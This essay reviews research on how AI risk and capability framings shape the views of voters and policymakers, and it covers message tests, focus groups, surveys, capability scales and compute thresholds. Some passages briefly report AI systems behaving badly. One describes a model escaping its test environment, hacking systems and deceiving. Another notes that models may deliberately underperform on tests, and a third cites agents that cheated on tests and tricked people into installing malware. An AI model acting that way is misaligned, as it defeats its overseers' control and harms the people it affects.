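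Fewer signatures also don't necessarily mean less concern. Participants could choose among an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic petition. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, while the balanced statement reduced support for the optimistic petition by 3.4 points. People who read two sides may have become less sure that any petition was right.

Across all groups, almost 43% said they would sign the petition, but only about 3% of the sample signed it on Change.org, or one in fourteen of those who had said yes. The link came at the end of the survey, when many people were probably ready to stop. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements, so the experiment can't show whether any statement changed how many people signed.

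The effects on policy views had disappeared when 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected a lasting difference of 6.7 points between the pessimistic group and the control group, but could easily have missed a difference half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, which could also have affected the answers. Still, a single reading seems to have had little lasting effect on policy views. This result doesn't show whether repeated exposure does more, which matters for phrases that people meet every week.

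### Predicted dates

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes the closest test of a forecast like Musk's, an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they told some of the 2,440 American adults in the study that experts expected "transformative AI" to be able to replace workers in professions from software engineering to nursing. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and a third in 2060. A control group got no date.

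Taken together, the three groups were more worried about technological unemployment than the control group was, but no more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. An earlier date did not generally make people more worried. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. (The same article states elsewhere that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

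If the explanation is right, a claim that AI will outdo everyone by the end of the year may persuade fewer people than a more modest forecast. But the 2060 group may not have been the most worried. The three groups may have differed very little, even though the result was significant for 2060 and not for 2026 or 2030.

The lack of effect on policy opinions is also less certain than it sounds. Four equal groups would have had about 610 people each. If a policy question split opinion evenly, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of 5.6 points, so an effect the size of the 4 points that Battiston and colleagues found for their balanced statement could easily be missed.

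### Asking people which message is best

Campaigners often want to know which of several messages to use, and asking people to choose is a cheaper way to find out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans this way in October 2025 and reported the results in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Their organizations include the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI risk, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

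Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest. Preferences varied by age, gender and preferred candidate, but existential risk was the lowest or second-lowest theme in most groups.

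The random draw makes the ranking fair, because no message always appears beside weak ones. But the test isn't a framing experiment, because everyone saw a mixture of messages and there was no control group that saw none. The results show which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their beliefs.

A message can also rank last and still be effective. Suppose six messages would raise support for regulation by 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 points. Participants who could sense these differences would consistently choose the sixth as the least compelling, even though it would still raise support half as much as the best one. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme", but their method can only show that it is less popular than the alternatives.

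With three messages per theme, one unpopular message can also pull down the average. The mental health theme scored below zero largely because of a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though both concern mass death. This suggests that existential risk messages did worse less because of the size of the danger than because it is hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues favor a similar explanation, along with exponential growth bias and people's reluctance to think about death, but the message test measured none of these causes.

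A randomized experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia provides better evidence for the value of concrete messages. Each participant read a story about an AI risk, which either followed a single victim or gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Both kinds of story raised concern, but stories about a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

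A theme that does well in message tests may not lead people to act. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own job with politics, and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility. This weakens the case for the paper's recommendation to build a political campaign on jobs.

### A real incident as a message

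Engagious, the polling firm whose research found support for six AI policies whether or not people worried about catastrophe, compared two ways of making catastrophe believable. In July and August 2026, it held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

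The July script argued that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped treating warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

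There are good reasons to think the incident would persuade better. A conservative who distrusts technology executives can dismiss their warnings as self-promotion, but an event doesn't depend on their credibility in the same way. A warning from Altman about very intelligent AI is also mostly about ability, while the incident was about what a model did with its ability and how it got access it wasn't supposed to have, which matter more directly for danger.

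However, Engagious changed more than the executives' warnings between the two rounds. In August it added an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which gave people a familiar reference point. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better. The August participants were new and had lived through several more weeks of AI news. Engagious describes its results only in words, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. The next step would be to keep the rest of the script the same and randomly give half of a large sample the executives' warnings and the other half the incident.

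Engagious also tested an optimistic script, but participants did not believe many of its claims about exponential improvements in health, food production and the economy.

### Audiences before and after

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity, as he does in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

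In one question, participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because participants chose among seven ranges and the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

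The 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, changed their estimates most, raising them by an average of 12 points. None of them lowered their estimates. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Participants' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and the increase was again largest among newcomers.

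Kestin and Soares report that a result this lopsided is 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as it would be if moves up and down were equally likely. Chance is a poor explanation. But the study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors. People who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Also, 40 people who filled in the first survey were never matched to a second, possibly because some of them were unconvinced and left.

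The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters shown the same sentence in a 2023 poll. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument and questions can shift the views of interested people who are new to the subject, but much weaker evidence about people who would never attend such a talk.

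Informal tests have generally found effects in the same direction. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Slate Star Codex blog readers' concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale after they read essays on it. Wilson's pilot study used a three-minute explainer on superintelligence that drew on Ajeya Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. Afterwards, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% more supportive of regulation.

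Wilson's explainer is unusually close to the "smarter than any human" framing, since its analogy works only if the adult is much more capable than the child. Unlike the phrase alone, it also explains why such a gap would be dangerous. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll meant to test arguments for AI risk separately. Its author calls the poll "small and scrappy", and it went through four versions because the first results were so confusing.

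### Concern, policy and action

Several of these studies measured more than one outcome, and the outcomes often moved by different amounts.

| Message | Beliefs about AI | Views on policy | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI's risks | Expected effects on daily life 0.80 points worse, out of 7 | Regulation 0.21 points more important | Not measured |
| Pessimistic political statement | No change in expected risk to own job | Demand for intervention up 6.7 points | No significant change |
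| Any date for transformative AI | More worry about unemployment | No change | Not measured |
| Talk at Harvard | Probability of catastrophe up 6 points | Strong agreement that it is a priority up 12 points | Not measured |

Worry and support for policy did not always change together. The pessimistic statement made more participants want politicians to intervene, but it did not make them think their own jobs were in greater danger. They seem to have been thinking about society rather than themselves. The predicted dates raised worry without changing policy views.

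Policy views may move less partly because many people already favor regulation, as the polls show. Someone who rates regulation 7 out of 7 before reading an alarming article can't rate it higher afterwards. How specific the policy question is also matters. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the three statements had clearly different effects on whether people thought politicians should do something, but similar effects on support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies. Even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for these policies.

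A campaigner who wants a particular law would learn little from a test that measured only fear. A company worried that talk of superintelligence will bring regulation can't infer from rising concern alone that it will.

### What an IQ score might do

Several experiments have studied how people generalize from an AI's performance, which is more directly relevant to IQ scores than the risk messages are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants judged their own abilities and those of other people and AI systems. They expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own.

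Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto AI. By that reasoning, a system that can solve a hard mathematics problem must also be able to read a clock. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a study of 7,200 decisions by 240 participants, found that experience with an AI on one task affected what people expected of it on an unrelated one.

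Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks of how people generalize from a model's right and wrong answers. People generalized in consistent, predictable ways that did not match how the models behaved. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them. People who see a strong model succeed at one task may trust it with others that it can't do.

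Together these studies give good reason to expect that a headline about an IQ of 136 will mislead people about how much a model's abilities vary from task to task, but they don't show whether it will make people more afraid. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found that people who thought an AI was more accurate handed it more of their decisions. A high IQ score might therefore make a person trust the system too much, fear it more, or both.

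The studies also suggest that a capability profile will not automatically correct the mistake. If people still expect an AI's abilities to go together after watching it succeed at one thing and fail at another, a low score in a table may not change their minds. A profile might work better if it described the specific failure, such as misreading half of all clock faces.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could describe the same model differently to five random groups. One group would be told that it has an IQ of 136 and another that it is smarter than nearly all humans, while the third would get a short profile, the fourth its time horizon, and the fifth only its name. Participants would guess how often the model succeeds at a dozen specific tasks, from contest mathematics to reading a clock. The researchers could then run the model on those tasks to measure which description led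 to the most accurate guesses. Participants would also estimate the probability of a catastrophe, state which policies they support, and get a chance to act, such as by writing to a representative. Repeating the questions two months later would show whether any effects lasted.

The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on a question that splits people evenly, each group would need about 1,570 people, or 7,800 in all. That is fewer than took part in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi or by Battiston and colleagues. But if one sentence moves opinion by only about three points, as the warning in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment did, the study would need nearly 22,000 people.

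## What policymakers are told and how they respond

Officials and legislators decide more than voters do, and they get longer documents with room for qualifications. Over 100 experts, chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, wrote one of these, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report calls AI's performance jagged and says this "makes it difficult to assess general-purpose AI capabilities with a single metric". In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia.

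One list for policymakers replaces an overall score with five things that most experts agree AI can do and five that it can't. According to the list, AI systems could converse fluently and solve graduate-level exam problems, for example, but couldn't carry out projects lasting several days by themselves or solve mathematical problems that require new insight. Officials can understand such a list without knowing any benchmarks, but those two limits soon needed revising. AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture by July, and in November METR estimated that AI could complete tasks that take human experts about a working week, with a 50% success rate.

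The forecasts became outdated just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put the best score at 88% on a set that also includes harder problems.

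### Half an hour or several hours

Bengio and colleagues write at the front of their report that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. The press release from Bengio's office, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), gives the length as "multiple hours". Both figures are defensible, and they differ mainly in the success rate required. The best systems in the data succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks and 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours.

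A reader of the half-hour figure might picture a tool for small chores, while a reader of the press release might picture one that replaces a morning's work. A curve like METR's, drawn through both points, implies that the same systems would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks and 24% of eight-hour tasks. They can therefore complete many tasks longer than half an hour, but may fail at tasks that take "multiple hours". The longer figure is about five times the shorter one, a gap equal to 16 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time that Bengio and colleagues use.

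The best reason to use an 80% success rate is that it is closer to what most people mean when they say a machine can do something. But "reliably" overstates the performance of a system that fails one time in five, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge later in the report that many workplaces probably need a higher success rate before they let a system work alone.

An official worried about cyberattacks may care more about lower success rates. An attacker who succeeds against 30% of targets has an 83% chance of breaking into at least one of five, if the outcomes are independent. Retrying the same target may help much less, because AI systems tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. So the 80% figure suits an employer or a labor ministry, but it could give a security agency too much reassurance.

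Both figures were also out of date when the report was published. They match METR's results for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. In the month the report came out, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, and it later put that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, six times the figure in the report. The delay affected the figure about as much as the choice of success rate did.

The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, left the success rate out of its executive summary. The summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months for "certain software tasks" and concludes that, at this pace, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. A diplomat who reads only the summary can't tell whether agents would complete those tasks nearly always or half the time.

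### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a profile of AI capabilities for governments. It worked with about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts to divide human ability into nine areas, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024.

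| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Programs for logistics planning and for checking designs |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
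| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and factory automation |

The OECD rates the best system of any kind in each area, so no single machine has this profile. The creativity rating comes from AlphaZero, while language models typically reach only level 2. This method is reasonable for an education ministry that wants to know what technology as a whole can do, but it would mislead someone who read the table as a description of ChatGPT.

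Levels on different scales aren't equivalent either. AI doesn't stop making up facts until level 5 of the knowledge scale, but it can evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonize the scales. The nine ratings average 2.4, but that number has no clear meaning, and the OECD sensibly doesn't publish it.

In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD contrasts its approach with Google DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI as a system that "outperforms 100% of humans" across all tasks. It argues that such definitions are abstract and hard to measure, whereas its own levels describe what AI can do in words officials understand. Human abilities also change slowly, so the scales should stay useful as benchmarks fall out of use.

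The OECD's scales don't support its suggestion that officials could weigh "AGI-level" risks by checking whether AI has reached level 5. Some planning programs at level 2 are already superhuman in their narrow fields. None of the nine scales covers hacking, so a government that waited for level 5 would have had no warning of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

The scales work better for the purpose they were designed for. The OECD (2026) has since matched them to occupations and found that language and reasoning systems could affect some jobs most, while robots and machine vision could most affect others. A ministry planning retraining could act on that difference, which an overall score would not show.

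### Britain's measurements

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI systems itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers more than 30 systems and uses a different measure for each kind of risk. It rates hacking tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report, and one model completed tasks that usually require more than ten years' experience. For software, the report gives models' success rate on tasks of an hour or more, which rose from under 5% to over 40%.

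It reports that the best models scored 60% higher than people with doctorates on a set of difficult open-ended biology questions. The experts averaged 38%, which implies that the models scored about 61%. An official who read only that AI had "far surpassed" biologists might not guess that the best models still missed nearly 40% of the marks.

The institute's comparison of novices is more useful for judging danger. It found that people without scientific training who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus as those who used only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply a success rate of 54% with AI, and 60% would imply 88%. Writing a workable protocol is only one step toward making a virus, but the result measures what AI lets an unskilled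 person do, which no comparison with the smartest human could show.

The executive summary is less careful, stating that performance in some areas "is doubling every eight months," when the measure that doubled was the length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time. A longer task isn't proportionally harder, and a success rate of 60% can't double because it can't exceed 100%. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers presented the results as "hard numbers" in place of speculation, but the institute warned readers not to treat them as a forecast.

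Later estimates supported that warning. By February 2026 the institute had cut its December estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7, and in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A department planning its defenses around the December figure would have prepared for about half the growth that the February figure implies.

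The May update also shows how to report a single number well. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in its test set and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task. Without that limit, recent models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon. A minister won't repeat all these conditions in a speech, but an adviser who has read them can stop the minister from claiming that the 16-minute figure applies to all kinds of work.

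### One threshold or several

Lawmakers in Europe and California chose a single number to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

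A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. It is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

The European presumption covers this model, but the Californian law doesn't. Two people with the same inputs will get the same answer, which is the strongest argument for a threshold of this kind. Tests of ability are much easier to dispute. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend on the prompt and the examples, so it is hard to prove that a system can't do something dangerous. The United Nations panel adds that models may recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Doing so would not change a measurement of the computing power used to train them.

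Training compute is a poor measure of danger that gets worse over time. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers need between a half and a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same performance. A system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take between 2.5 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would then fall below California's threshold at either rate, and below Europe's at the faster one. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, in some cases using as few as 1,000 examples.

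A model's abilities can also change while it stays on the same side of a compute threshold. The UK institute tested two versions of Mythos, and only the later one completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small, undefended company networks. It broke into the harder network in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who knew only that both versions exceeded 10^26 operations would have had no reason to expect this difference.

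Neither law relies on the number alone. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses none. Covered companies then have to assess specific dangers, which in California include expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. It is sensible to use the number to decide which companies are covered rather than what they assess, because a simple number is most useful where companies would otherwise argue about whether the law applies to them.

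Companies' own safety policies are mostly based on specific abilities. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. OpenAI's, revised that April, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. One threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that kind of help, which an IQ score or a count of operations doesn't measure.

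These thresholds relate more directly to the danger but are harder for outsiders to enforce. Each company judges how much help from its own product is "meaningful." The United Nations panel points out that developers set the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or external verification. A law that adopted them would need an independent tester, and the UK institute's experience suggests the tester would have to replace its tests every few months.

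### What legislators click on

The best direct evidence on legislators comes from a field experiment in late 2021. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports how US state legislators reacted to different ways of presenting AI. Some got a message from a civil society organization with a story about, for example, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition with China. Others got neutral expert information with fact sheets, and a control group got only basic information about the organization.

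The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, and whether they registered for or attended a webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control group, and expert information worked equally well. The 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 legislators in the control group had engaged, 13 in 100 would have done so after a story.

Schiff and Schiff call the result surprising because people in AI policy value technical expertise so highly. The result suggests that a striking figure has no automatic advantage over an account of one person's arrest. But a click shows interest, not agreement, and it may have come from a legislator's assistant. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, and its stories were about present harms and national rivalry. A legislator who has since heard dozens of claims about superintelligence might react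 differently to another one.

Surveys can measure what officials believe, but not why they believe it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 690 local officials, whose approval of AI varied widely across uses such as self-driving cars and surgery. Officials don't simply apply one general opinion of AI to every use, at least when a survey asks about particular ones.

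*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Tkeshelashvili writes in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Their expectations are much closer to those of AI company heads than to those of the AI experts whose median date for AGI was 2050, though the definitions may differ.

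The survey's main finding is that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. That majority would include someone who estimates a 5% risk and would accept up to 5%, even though that person finds the risk acceptable. The survey's foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias, but a larger sample doesn't correct for who agrees to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the work. According to the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, so the results may not reflect the views of people now in office.

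The respondents also disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control before it mattered, but they agreed that the government lacks its own capacity to test AI. That agreement may be the most useful result for a policymaker, because even people who expect superintelligence soon can want better measurements of existing systems.

### Repetition and influence

Some members of Congress have adopted the language of superintelligence. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis that scores members' public statements, counts roughly 20 members, less than 4% of Congress, as "AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AGI seriously. They don't seem to share one view of the danger. Senators Bernie Sanders and Richard Blumenthal also worry about safety, while Representative Rick Crawford doesn't discuss existential risk.

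Sanders's bill is the clearest case of legislation linked to such a framing. Nguyen and Fithian, the statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data, say METR's graph helped prompt calls for a slowdown from him and others. Common Dreams reported that in September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing AI development until guardrails are in place and banning superintelligence. But this doesn't show that the graph changed his mind. AI company employees were speaking out at the same time, and a senator who already wanted a slowdown would have good reason to cite a steep curve.

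In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws cite incidents in which AI agents schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They call this "a warning shot". Their argument is based on what the agents did and doesn't require the agents to be smarter than humans. But the lawmakers had sponsored their laws before making the statement, so it shows which evidence they find useful, not what first persuaded them.

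Votes are even harder to explain, because legislators also follow their parties. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, study how partisan triggers affected early state AI policymaking, which had at first appeared bipartisan. If a party's leaders take a position on AI, members may vote for it whatever they think of an AI model's time horizon. To show that a framing changed votes, a researcher would need to compare legislators who saw it with similar ones who didn't. No published study seems to have done this for an IQ score, a claim about superintelligence or METR's graph.

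Researchers could run part of that test by email. They could tell half of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States that AI succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour programming tasks, tell the other half that it succeeds 50% of the time on two-hour ones, and ask them all whether AI needs new rules. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, they would need about 3,100 answers, which is a response rate of more than 40%. Few surveys of politicians come close to that, but researchers can record whether each person who gets the email clicks on it.
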